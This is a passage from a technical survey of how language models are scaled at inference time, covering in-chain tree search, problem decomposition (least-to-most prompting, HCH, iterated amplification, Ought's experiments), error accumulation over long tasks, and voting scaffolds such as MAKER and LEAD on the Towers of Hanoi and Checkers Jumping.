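| GSM8K | 55.8% | 55.9% | 62.3% | 61.6% |

Separating the branches more than doubled accuracy on the Game of 24 compared with the model trained to write the whole search in one chain. This comparison is the most informative because both models learned from failed branches as well as successful ones. The result fits the earlier experiments with recursive models, where hiding irrelevant text helped on problems longer than those in training. Tree of Thoughts had a harder task because its underlying model had learned only from correct solutions.

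TSLM also stopped without an answer on 97 of 100 sets of numbers that cannot make 24, while the other trained models almost always gave an invalid solution. But its large gains came on puzzles where the researchers could use the rules to generate complete search trees for training. For GSM8K, they had to build trees from a model's own attempts and the known solutions, and TSLM did no better than Tree of Thoughts.

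*Efficient and Trainable Language Model Test-Time Scaling via Local Branch Routing* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that branches at every token. The model samples three candidates for the next token and processes all of them. A small added network compares the model's internal states for each candidate and keeps one. Reinforcement learning trains the model and the added network together. On AIME 2025, a model with 1.5 billion weights scored 11.3% with an ordinary chain of thought, 12.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 15.8% with this method.

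Yin and colleagues limited answers to 4,096 tokens, which leaves little room for backtracking. On AIME 2024, their model scored 10.2% with an ordinary chain of thought and 15.1% with their method. DeepSeek reports 28.9% for the same model with an ordinary chain, probably because its test allowed longer answers. If so, the higher length limit raised the score more than the branching did.

### Which tasks suit which form

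Search inside a chain of thought works best when a solution has many dependent steps and mistakes become visible along the way, as in Sudoku or a long derivation. It also suits problems without a reliable evaluator of partial solutions, since final answers alone are enough to train the model to search.

Independent samples or an outside search do better than a single chain of thought when solutions are short and easy to check, as in Countdown, or when running a program provides information that the model can't work out reliably. Wei and colleagues find tree search most effective where final answers can be checked reliably. They report typical gains of 10% to 40% over greedy decoding in mathematics and programming, but greedy decoding is a much weaker baseline than a reasoning model's chain of thought. Outside search is also better when answers are needed quickly, because branches can run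 in parallel, or when a search would overflow the context window. Even in Countdown, a written-out search with five numbers can take 60,000 tokens.

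## Splitting a problem into subproblems

Decomposition gives each model call a smaller problem, which the model may be able to solve even when it cannot solve the whole problem. Tree search instead tries different ways to solve the same problem.

### What counts as a decomposition

A decomposition consists of a split into subproblems, a solution to each, and a rule for combining the solutions into an answer to the original problem. For 47 × 86, the split is 40 × 86 and 7 × 86, the solutions are 3,440 and 602, and the rule is addition. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes the process with two operations. "Decompose" means asking for answers to simpler tasks, and "respond" means using whatever answers have come back to carry out the current task. Repeating these operations produces a tree whose lowest tasks are simple enough to do directly.

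A plan is not always a decomposition. "Find the hard case, deal with it, then write up the proof" is a reasonable plan, but its middle step may be as hard as the original problem. A chain of thought can contain a decomposition, but the model works on all the parts in one text and can draw on everything it has written so far. Dividing the work into roles, such as programmer and reviewer, doesn't make the problem smaller, because the reviewer still has to understand the whole program.

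Some subproblems depend on others. A scaffold can send off 40 × 86 and 7 × 86 at the same time, but to find the capital of Hamlet's country, it must first identify the country as Denmark.

### The compositionality gap

Questions like the one about Hamlet need two facts, or hops. In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues coined the term "compositionality gap" for a model's failures on such questions when it can answer both single-hop questions correctly. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) defines the gap as the difference between a model's success rate on the whole task and the product of its success rates on the parts. A model that gets each hop right 90% of the time should answer 81% of the combined questions correctly. If it answers 50% correctly, the gap is 31 points.

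Press and colleagues found that the gap did not shrink as models grew. To narrow it, they proposed self-ask, which prompts the model to write a follow-up question, answer it, and repeat until it can answer the original question. This usually happens in a single call, so self-ask is a chain of thought organised into subquestions.

Later studies still find the gap. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 two-hop questions, each in two wordings:

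| Model | First hop | Second hop | Both hops together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20 | 20 | 12 or 14, depending on wording |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19 | 20 | 12 or 11 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 20 | 20 | 11 in either wording |

The models often stopped at the intermediate answer and gave "Denmark" as the capital. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), earlier studies of models' internal workings found that a model may retrieve the intermediate answer correctly but fail to use it in its later layers.

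In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), a model trained on artificial biographies answered 97% of single-fact questions but almost no two-hop ones. Adding text that combined facts helped it answer new two-hop questions about the people in that text, but not about anyone else. The model had apparently learned more about those people rather than how to combine facts in general. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports a smaller gap on multilingual questions, with failure rates of up to 18% even though the models had answered both sub-questions correctly.

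The largest of these gaps come from small models and from answers without written reasoning. A reasoning model will normally write "Denmark" before it looks for the capital, which turns one two-hop question into two single-hop ones. The gap therefore supports writing out intermediate answers, but gives little reason to put them in separate calls.

### Least-to-most prompting

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made splitting the problem a separate stage. The scaffold first asks the model to list subproblems from easiest to hardest. It then asks the model to solve them in order, ending with the original question, and adds each answer to the next prompt.

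One of their tasks was to join the last letters of a list of words, so that "think, machine, learning" gives "keg". The model splits the list into "think", "think, machine" and the full list. Once it knows that the first two words give "ke", it only has to add the "g". The examples in the prompt had at most three words, while the test lists had up to twelve. With code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, the results were:

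| Method | 4 words | 8 words | 12 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Chain of thought | 84.2% | 50.2% | 31.8% |
| Least-to-most | 94.0% | 83.0% | 74.0% |

Least-to-most prompting used more calls and longer prompts than chain-of-thought prompting. Prompt length doesn't explain the difference in scores, because giving the chain-of-thought prompt eight examples raised its score on twelve words only to 38.4%. However, the researchers did not equalise the number of calls. The mistakes that remained with least-to-most prompting were mostly in joining the last letters. The model usually found the right letters but dropped or doubled one. In one case it added "w" to "dte" and got "dte".

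The gain was larger on SCAN, a test in which a model translates commands into actions. For example, "look thrice after jump" becomes one jump followed by three looks. On commands that needed longer action sequences than any in the benchmark's training set, least-to-most prompting scored 99.7%, compared with 16.2% for chain of thought. The researchers had written examples of how to split commands, along with 14 translations meant to cover the whole command language. The result therefore shows that the model could apply a splitting method to longer commands, but doesn't show whether it could invent one.

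Least-to-most prompting helped much less on ordinary word problems. On GSM8K it scored 62.4%, compared with 60.9% for chain of thought. It did better on problems with at least five steps (45.2% against 39.1%) but slightly worse on those with two. Zhou and colleagues found that the model could solve almost all of the problems it had failed once the researchers split them by hand. They remark that someone who can break such a problem into solvable parts has essentially solved it. The handwritten splits thus supplied much of the solution, and the model could not reliably find such splits itself.

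Prompts that show a model how to split problems also transferred poorly between subjects. A model shown how to break down a word problem did not learn to break down "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", which requires comparing when Aristotle lived with when the laptop was invented.

### The case for unlimited decomposition

If a model can solve small problems, and large problems always split into small ones, then enough splitting might seem to put any problem within reach. This argument needs five premises:

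1. Hard problems split into easier ones, and these split again until the parts are small.
2. The model can find such a split.
3. The model can solve the smallest parts.
4. The model can combine the answers.
5. Errors along the way do not overwhelm the result.

The theorem that every computable problem can be split recursively gives the argument only limited support, because the proof starts from an algorithm that already solves the problem. The premise about errors is partly separate, since it also depends on how often calls fail and what catches their mistakes.

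The best-known version of the idea is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", which the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2016. In HCH, a person can put questions to a machine that answers exactly as that person would with access to the same machine. The person in effect consults copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a practical version limited to n calls in total, and removing that limit gives HCH. Christiano offered HCH as a precise definition of a person's considered judgement, and left open how capable it would be.

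Iterated amplification uses decomposition to train a model. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes it for tasks too complex for a person to perform or judge, such as designing a transit system. A person breaks a question into subquestions, several copies of the model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. In the next round, the person works with the improved model, which can handle larger subquestions.

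Christiano and colleagues assume less than the five premises suggest, only that H can coordinate several copies of X, however inefficiently, to do better than one copy. Even if ten copies together did just 10% better than one, X could learn from them. If every round brought a 10% improvement and training preserved it, 25 rounds would bring more than a tenfold improvement. But the assumption has to hold in every round, and progress stops once no available way of splitting the problem helps.

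Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied the same question under the name factored cognition. *Factored Cognition* defines this as breaking sophisticated learning and reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. Ought treated the claim that this works for difficult problems as a hypothesis and tested it with human participants.

### Training a model on its own subanswers

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five artificial tasks, including finding the shortest path through a network and evaluating a long series of definitions. In another task, the system had to apply the same rearrangement of 64 items many times and report where an item ended up. To find where an item is after 20 rearrangements, the system finds where it is after ten, then where ten more send it from there. It splits each set of ten again, and continues until it only has to find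 where a single rearrangement sends an item, which it can look up.

The model began with random answers. It first learned to answer questions that needed no help, then questions it could answer by combining those answers, and so on. It eventually learned all five tasks, at worst somewhat more slowly than a model trained on the correct answers. Each question took about twice as much computation. The method used 6,000 to 24,000 example decompositions per task, while training on the correct answers used tens of millions of them.

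These results support the premises about small parts, combining and errors, at least on tasks with exact rules. The experiments did not test whether a person or a model could find the splits, because the researchers had programmed them in. Christiano and colleagues state that the experiments provide no evidence on whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

### People who saw only a fragment

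Ought's experiments used people in place of model calls. Many subquestions in such experiments are too easy to be informative, so Ought (2018) gave some participants full background information and unlimited time to answer the easy ones directly. The other participants could then focus on the parts where decomposition might fail.

A later experiment by Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge a claim about a film review without reading the review. An expert who had read it made a claim, for example that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations, and supported it with subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge then saw a single step, either the main claim with its subclaims or one subclaim with its quotations. The main claim passed only if the judges accepted every step.

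With the best settings, Ought's method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69%. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. Ought chose these settings after seeing the results, and other reasonable settings gave 59% or 55%. The trees averaged about four steps, so judges who passed each valid step 81% of the time would accept only about 42% of the true claims, assuming independent judgements.

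The experts had read the whole review before they built the argument, so this experiment also didn't test whether a problem can be split without understanding the whole. Its difficulties came from relying on short quotations. For example, one false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. Quotations calling the activists "rich kids" and "brats" seemed to support it. The rest of the review made clear that they were immature adults, but no short quotation did.

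### Summarising a book piece by piece

Wu and colleagues used decomposition to summarise whole books, mostly novels of more than 100,000 words, with models from the GPT-3 family that could process only 2,048 tokens at a time. They split each book into passages using a fixed rule. The model summarised the passages, then summarised groups of summaries, and continued until one summary remained. To train the model, people wrote and compared summaries at each level, which was much faster than reading a whole book for every comparison.

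For the test, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and more than 15% received a 5, but on average the model's summaries were clearly worse than those written by people. Many read like lists of events. The ratings for whole books were lower than those for any single step, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors that accumulated from one step to the next.

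The higher-level summaries also left out some information. Another model used the summaries to answer questions about stories. Its answers scored 21.0 for overlap with the correct answers when it read the summaries one level below the top, and 18.5 when it read only the final summary. Part of this loss is unavoidable because the final summary is much shorter.

A current model can read most novels in one call, so length alone is no longer a reason to split them. The experiment still shows that a model can misread a passage when each call sees only part of the text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the main character's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he had proposed marriage.

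### A proof that turns on one idea

Decomposition relies on the premises that hard problems can be split and that the model can find the split. These premises are least secure when a solution depends on a new idea. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* raises the case of Srinivasa Ramanujan, a mathematician famous for sudden insights. In one anecdote, he heard a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as those to its right.

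This version splits easily. The two totals are equal when

x² = n(n + 1) / 2

so a scaffold could give each value of n to a separate call, which would check whether the right-hand side is a square. The answer is n = 288 and x = 204.

Ramanujan instead gave a continued fraction (a fraction with further fractions nested in its denominator) that produced every solution, for streets of any length. Checking one n after another can never do that. One way to find such an answer is to rewrite the condition as

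(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1

This means that (2n + 1) / 2x is very close to √2, and the continued fraction for √2 produces the right approximations. For instance, 17/12 gives n = 8 and x = 6, 99/70 gives n = 49 and x = 35, and 577/408 gives the answer to the original puzzle. The general problem has no obvious parts to delegate before this rewriting, but afterwards the remaining work splits into routine parts.

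A scaffold could use one call to propose twenty possible approaches and other calls to try them. This is a sensible method, but it is a search over ideas rather than a decomposition of the problem. It works only if the model has a realistic chance of proposing the right idea and something recognises its value. Decomposition can make each approach easier to test, but the idea still has to come from a single call or from several calls that each supply part of it.

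### The tone of a novel

Wu and colleagues describe a novel in which small details gradually suggest love or resentment. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so the theme may be missing from the summaries even though it runs through the whole book.

This failure depends partly on what the calls return. Suppose each of 300 pages contains a faint hint that points to the right reading 55% of the time, independently of the others. The hints are lost if the calls omit evidence this weak, but if each call returns the reading its page favors, a majority vote is right about 96% of the time. The problem can then be split, but only by someone who already knows to ask about resentment, and discovering that question might require a first reading of the whole book.

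Irony is harder, because other pages can reverse the meaning of a passage. Ought describes quotations that made a claim seem more than 60% likely on their own but less than 10% likely in the full review. Voting can't correct this, since the calls would err in the same direction with high confidence. Ought also found a paragraph that was clearly favourable to a film, although no single sentence gave much indication of the film's quality. More quotations or a deeper tree might have conveyed this, but whoever built the tree would first have had to notice the effect.

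### A skill that nobody can put into words

Native speakers can often tell that a sentence sounds wrong without knowing which rule it breaks. A scaffold could use separate model calls to check the sentence's grammar, vocabulary and word order, but it would still need to judge whether the sentence sounds natural. A single call can do this if the model learned how in training. If it didn't, splitting the question doesn't help, because no call can write down the missing skill for another to use.

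Some skills can be replaced by slow, explicit steps. Someone who starts a mathematics textbook in the middle can look up each definition and follow every rule, but without the intuition that the earlier exercises build. Helpers who each start fresh and have only fifteen minutes would have to replace that intuition with many written steps, which may be possible in principle but still take far too long.

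Iterated amplification partly solves this problem because the model keeps learning between rounds and doesn't have to keep using the split that produced its training data. Christiano and colleagues expect that it may learn to treat a problem as a whole, which they note can be much more efficient than solving separate pieces. But the model can learn only from the answers that explicit splitting produces, so some split must already give answers that reflect the skill.

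### Larger parts, shared notes and a new split

A scaffold doesn't have to use the smallest possible parts. Pushkin and Abbé compared different sizes on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of n pieces swap places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The prompt explained the winning strategy, so the models only had to carry it out. Using a separate call for each move usually worked better than producing the whole solution at once, but the models repeatedly made the same mistake in a few positions, and with one move per call, nothing that came later could reveal the mistake.

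LEAD samples several versions of the next move. If they disagree, it has the model work out the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, then compares the results. Using LEAD, OpenAI's o4-mini solved the 195-move puzzle with 13 pieces on each side in 76% of runs. Solving it one move at a time failed beyond 11 pieces on each side. Larger subproblems helped because they gave the model enough context to detect a contradiction. They would also help settle the meaning of "hand" in *Pride and Prejudice*, where one chapter is enough context, but not a theme that depends on the whole novel.

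Shared notes give whoever solves a subproblem information about the rest of the problem. Wu and colleagues gave each model call summaries of earlier passages, which improved the results. Adding the original text of those passages made the results worse, because the models could read so little at once. Ought's taxonomy also includes a series of helpers who work on one problem in turn, each leaving notes for the next. Notes have to be short enough to read, so their writer must guess what will matter later and may leave out, for example, a clue in a detective novel that looks irrelevant until the last chapter.

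Ought tried this form of teamwork on programming problems in late 2018. Each volunteer had ten minutes to continue from the previous person's notes and code. They solved only four of the 40 problems they started, although many of the others received little work. On one problem, one wrong line went uncorrected through a chain of 41 people, who had too little time to understand the program and find the error. The volunteers were new to this way of working, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a practised team could do.

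A scaffold can also abandon a split that fails and try another, as a solver does when giving up on testing n³ − n one number at a time. The model therefore does not have to find the right split at the first attempt, but the scaffold has to be able to detect the failure. An unsolved part is a useful warning that the split may be wrong, though the part may only need more attempts. A book summary with the wrong tone, however, looks as complete as a correct one, so nothing prompts the scaffold to split the book differently.

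How much a new split helps also depends on whether the old one caused the failure. On GSM8K in 2022, models failed mainly because they lacked a good split. Pushkin and Abbé point to studies from 2025 in which reasoning models had a suitable split for puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi but could not reliably carry out hundreds of simple steps. Explaining the strategy to the models hardly improved their results, yet they could write a program that carried it out correctly. The puzzle is famous, so the models may have remembered its solution instead of working out how to divide it, but they had a suitable split either way.

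## How errors build up over many subtasks, and how voting corrects them

A decomposition can fail even when the split is right and every part is easy, because all the parts have to succeed. If each of s steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and nothing corrects a mistake, the whole task succeeds with probability

p^s

At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of finishing without an error falls from 37% for 100 steps to about one in 23,000 for 1,000. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to find the longest task that a model completes with probability t, which is ln t / ln p steps, where p is the accuracy per step. For even odds, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Gains that look negligible on a single-step test can therefore make much longer tasks possible. Even odds on a task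 of a million steps require an error rate of about one in 1.5 million.

### The dispute over the Towers of Hanoi

In the Towers of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves, 8 take 255 and 20 take 1,048,575.

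Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without tools. Claude solved the 5-disk version almost every time. The models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks, and with a few more they almost never succeeded. Near that point their chains of thought also got shorter, although they were well below the output length limit. Including the solution method in the prompt made little difference. The researchers concluded that the models' reasoning does not generalise beyond a certain complexity.

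Lawsen (2025) disagreed in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They were usually right and needed fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen admits there were too few trials for firm statistics. Lawsen also points out that some models deliberately cut their lists of moves short, and that some puzzles of another of the four types, River Crossing, had no solution.

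Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles and the versions with more than 12 disks, but kept their conclusion. With 8 disks, the models typically made their first wrong move around move 40 of 255, long before length limits could matter. They also failed at a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

Both sides have a point, since the models knew the method but could not follow it by hand for long. But a constant error rate per move doesn't explain this failure, because a model that gets through 31 moves 98% of the time should get through 255 moves about 85% of the time. Accumulated errors also can't easily explain a failure within 11 moves, where the model more likely had trouble finding a plan.

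Letting a model run code avoids much of the problem. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that frontier models solved 1% of its deepest problems without tools and 88% with code execution. But with code execution, a program carries out the steps, so the result is little evidence of how reliably the model could carry them out itself.

### Carrying out a given plan

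Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately from planning. They gave models a list of words, each with a number between −99 and 99, and then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But without written reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group they tested, was less than 50% likely to have made no mistakes by turn 15. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would take 69 turns to fall below 50%.

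One reason is that mistakes led to further mistakes. The researchers rewrote the earlier turns of the conversation so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were. Very large models were almost perfect after an error-free history, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected by earlier mistakes, even when every previous total was wrong. Models without reasoning did better when the scaffold showed them only the most recent turns. This also supports using separate calls, although any error in the total still carries over to the next call.

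Reasoning also let models do far more in one reply. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could add no more than six. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its score would correspond to about one mistake in 10,000 steps. These models date from 2025, but even an error rate ten times lower would make a million-step task practically impossible without error correction.

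### One step per call

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, describe a scaffold called MAKER that corrects errors after every step. It works as follows:

1. **Ask for one step.** A new call receives the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns the next move and the resulting position.
2. **Discard suspicious replies.** The scaffold throws away replies that are too long or badly formatted, and requests new ones.
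3. **Vote.** The scaffold keeps sampling until one answer has k more votes than any other. Two replies count as the same answer only if both the move and the new position match.
4. **Continue.** The winning position goes into the prompt for the next step.

Majority voting over whole answers, by contrast, can correct a mistake only if enough of the complete solutions are right. In a task with a million steps, there would almost never be even one correct solution.

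### How large a lead is enough

Suppose each sample gives the right answer with probability p and the same wrong answer otherwise. This is the worst case for a given p, because a wrong answer would build up a lead more slowly if the wrong votes were split among several answers.

Consider any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead, such as right, wrong, right, right for k = 2. Swapping every vote gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so it is also the ratio between the total chances of a right and a wrong result. One of the two answers eventually wins, and the chance that it is the right one is therefore

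1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

For s independent steps, the chance that every vote goes to the right answer is

(1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)^(−s)

With 20 disks and p = 0.99, the results are:

| Required lead, k | Average samples per step | Expected wrong steps | Chance of no wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 | 10,486 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 2.04 | 107 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 3.06 | 1.08 | 34% |
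| 4 | 4.08 | 0.01 | 99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong result 99 times less likely, so it also allows a task about 99 times as long at the same overall reliability. To succeed with probability t, the scaffold needs a lead of about

k = ln(s / ln(1/t)) / ln(p / (1 − p))

rounded up. For t = 95% this gives 3.7, so k must be 4.

The cost follows from the same quantities. Each sample adds one vote to the right answer's lead with probability p and takes one away with probability 1 − p, an average gain of 2p − 1. Reaching a lead of k therefore takes about k / (2p − 1) samples, and the whole task takes about

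s × k / (2p − 1)

calls. Since k grows as the logarithm of s, the total grows as s log s. The votes for a step can run in parallel, so the running time grows roughly in proportion to s.

The number of samples needed rises steeply as p approaches 50%. At p = 60%, the 20-disk task would need a lead of 42 votes and about 210 samples per step. Below 50%, a single wrong answer can be more common than the right one, and a larger k then makes the vote more likely to choose the wrong answer.

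Meyerson and colleagues also calculate that, for the same k, having each call cover m steps instead of one multiplies the cost by 1 / p^(m − 1), because a vote counts towards the right answer only if all m steps are right. At p = 0.99, the factor is 2.7 for calls of 100 steps and about 23,000 for calls of 1,000. They assume that p stays the same however many steps a call covers.

### A million moves without an error

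Before the full run, the researchers estimated the error rates of several models on a random sample of steps. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, because it had the lowest projected cost among the proprietary models. More expensive reasoning models would have added thousands of dollars to the total, even with fewer votes. For a 95% chance of success, their formula gave a required lead of three votes (k = 3), which is enough as long as no more than about 0.36% of the replies are wrong.

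The run made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Each step took at least three replies, for a total of more than three million. Nearly all the cost came from the first three rounds of voting, after which the number of undecided steps fell exponentially.

Discarding long replies mattered because they were much more likely to be wrong. About one in 1,000 replies of up to about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about one in ten longer replies. In one example, the model misread the position near the start, then kept repeating the same reasoning until it reached the 2,048-token limit used in the early rounds. The scaffold's final limit was 750 tokens.

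The errors were not fully independent. In a preliminary test, the researchers ran 10,000 steps twice and found no step that was wrong both times. But the test covered only about 1% of the puzzle and could easily have missed a few unusually hard steps. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on far more steps than independent errors would produce, at least before the scaffold discarded suspicious replies. Discarding those replies removed some of these double errors, which Meyerson and colleagues consider more important than the small drop in the average error rate.

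The hardest step, number 10,241, took 18 rounds. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in some replies the model mistook disk 14, at the bottom of one peg, for the top disk. It then moved disk 13 onto that peg, although disk 2 was on top. These replies wrote the new position in two different ways, which split their votes between two answers and made it easier for the right answer to get three votes ahead.

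### What came from outside

The researchers supplied a strategy simple enough to apply without planning. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The researchers also made each step a single move and chose what information each call received. Ordinary software stored the position and passed it to the next call. The same software could have applied the strategy itself and listed all the moves almost instantly. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say their aim was to test whether language models can carry out a very long procedure reliably.

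The scaffold did not check whether moves were legal. Before the vote, its format check rejected replies with missing brackets and replies whose position did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once.

In a smaller experiment, GPT-4.1 mini also had to find the decomposition. Some calls to the model proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, others voted on them, and the process repeated on each part. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This is encouraging, but long multiplication is a familiar procedure with well-known parts. The researchers leave open whether some important problems cannot be split into such small steps, or would take too much computation to split.

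### Steps that a model consistently gets wrong

The success formula assumes that errors are independent and that the right answer is the most likely one at every step. Pushkin and Abbé show that these assumptions do not always hold in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. Most steps had error rates near zero, but on a few steps o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time on the larger boards.

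Suppose a model gives the right answer to such a step 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. With k = 3, the right answer wins the vote 23% of the time, and with k = 10 it wins less than 2% of the time. One such step is enough to make an otherwise correct solution wrong.

The mistakes usually came from writing out the new board rather than choosing the move. On its hardest steps, o4-mini tended to omit one red piece from a long row of them, while GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. In the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate did not exceed 8% at any step, which helps explain why voting worked so well there.

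The table below shows the percentage of runs that solved the whole puzzle for single calls, voting with k = 3, and LEAD.

| Model | Pieces per side | Moves | One step per call | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
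| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 224 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 255 | 0% | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 288 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

Length alone can't explain these results. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved 96% of the 288-move puzzles but none of the 255-move ones. The formula's prediction is also wrong for puzzles with 11 pieces per side. If o4-mini's errors there were independent and equally likely at every step, its 14% success rate would mean that it gets each step right about 98.6% of the time. Voting with k = 3 should then succeed in more than 99.9% of runs, but it succeeded in only 76%.

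*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) proves that when voters' errors are correlated, some error remains however many of them vote. In its model, if each voter is wrong 10% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the group is still wrong about 3.5% of the time. That might be acceptable for a single decision, but a task of 100 such steps would succeed only about 3% of the time.

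*Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) warns that voting can reinforce a wrong rule that a model applies consistently. In its tests of how well models check mathematical reasoning, voting lowered GPT-OSS 20B's score on one type of question from 76.3% to 32.0%. If these are accuracies on the same questions, voting alone can't explain the whole drop. A majority vote lowers accuracy only on questions the model gets right no more than half the time, so it could not have lowered the score below about 53%. The voting runs probably differed in some other way.

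### Looking several moves ahead

When samples of the next move disagree and LEAD looks ahead, it discards any eight-move prediction from the previous position that contradicts the move already made. Each remaining prediction counts as a vote for the next move, and voting continues until one answer leads by three votes.

GPT-5.2's hardest step with 15 pieces per side shows why this works. The model got the step right 50% of the time when it started from the position just before that step, 74% when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. When it started one move earlier, its first predicted move was also right 74% of the time, so the failures probably began with that move. LEAD would discard the predictions that got that move wrong, because they contradict a move it has already accepted, and nearly all the remaining predictions would be right.

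For o4-mini, looking ahead slightly lowered accuracy on the average step but raised it on the hardest ones, so LEAD looks ahead only when samples disagree. If every sample gives the same wrong answer, LEAD therefore accepts it without looking ahead. With 13 pieces per side, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per solution with LEAD, compared with 1.5 million for voting and 460,000 for one call per move. LEAD also wasn't always better than voting, as Qwen's results with 14 pieces show.

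Cheaper remedies might also work. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models tend to fail on different steps, so a vote among several models might correct mistakes that one model makes consistently, though they did not test this. Their voting baseline also lacked MAKER's filter for suspicious replies. They doubt that such a filter would catch mistakes a model makes confidently, but a count of the pieces would reject every board with a missing or extra one. The right answer might then win the vote even where the model usually gets the step wrong. If software can check each part exactly, the model only has to produce the right answer once, and no vote is needed.

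## Recursive calls through code, on long inputs and long problems

In the million-move Towers of Hanoi run, the researchers decided how to split the task, and ordinary software passed the position from call to call. In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2026), the model does both jobs. The scaffold stores the input as a variable in a Python session, and the model writes code that inspects the text, cuts it into pieces and calls the model on them. The input can be far longer than the context window because the root call, which directs the work, never has to read all of it.

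### Counting questions by type

One of their test questions comes from OOLONG, a benchmark on combining information from all parts of a long text. The input lists 3,182 general-knowledge questions, each with an answer of one of six types, such as a number, a place or a person. The lines do not state the type. The task is to decide whether descriptions and abstract concepts are more common than numbers. Keyword search is of little use, since labelling a question requires understanding it. The scaffold works in a loop:

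1. **Store.** The scaffold puts the text into a variable and tells the model how long it is.
2. **Look.** The model writes code that prints the first few lines. The scaffold runs the code and shows the model a shortened version of the output.
3. **Call.** The model writes a function that sends a batch of questions to a fresh copy of the model and asks for their types. A loop applies the function to batch after batch.
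4. **Combine.** The code counts the labels and keeps the totals in variables.
5. **Return.** The model gives its answer, either by writing it out or by naming the variable that holds it.

The model can repeat the middle steps as often as it likes. In simplified form, the code for step 3 is very short:

```
for batch in batches:
    labels += ask_model("Give the type of each question: " + batch)
```

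With 30 questions per batch, these two lines make 107 calls. In the run that Zhang and colleagues describe, the open model Qwen3-Coder made several hundred calls and gave the right answer, at a cost of $0.38. However, the code they print labels only the first 1,000 questions, so the model may have estimated the answer from a sample, which the task did not allow.

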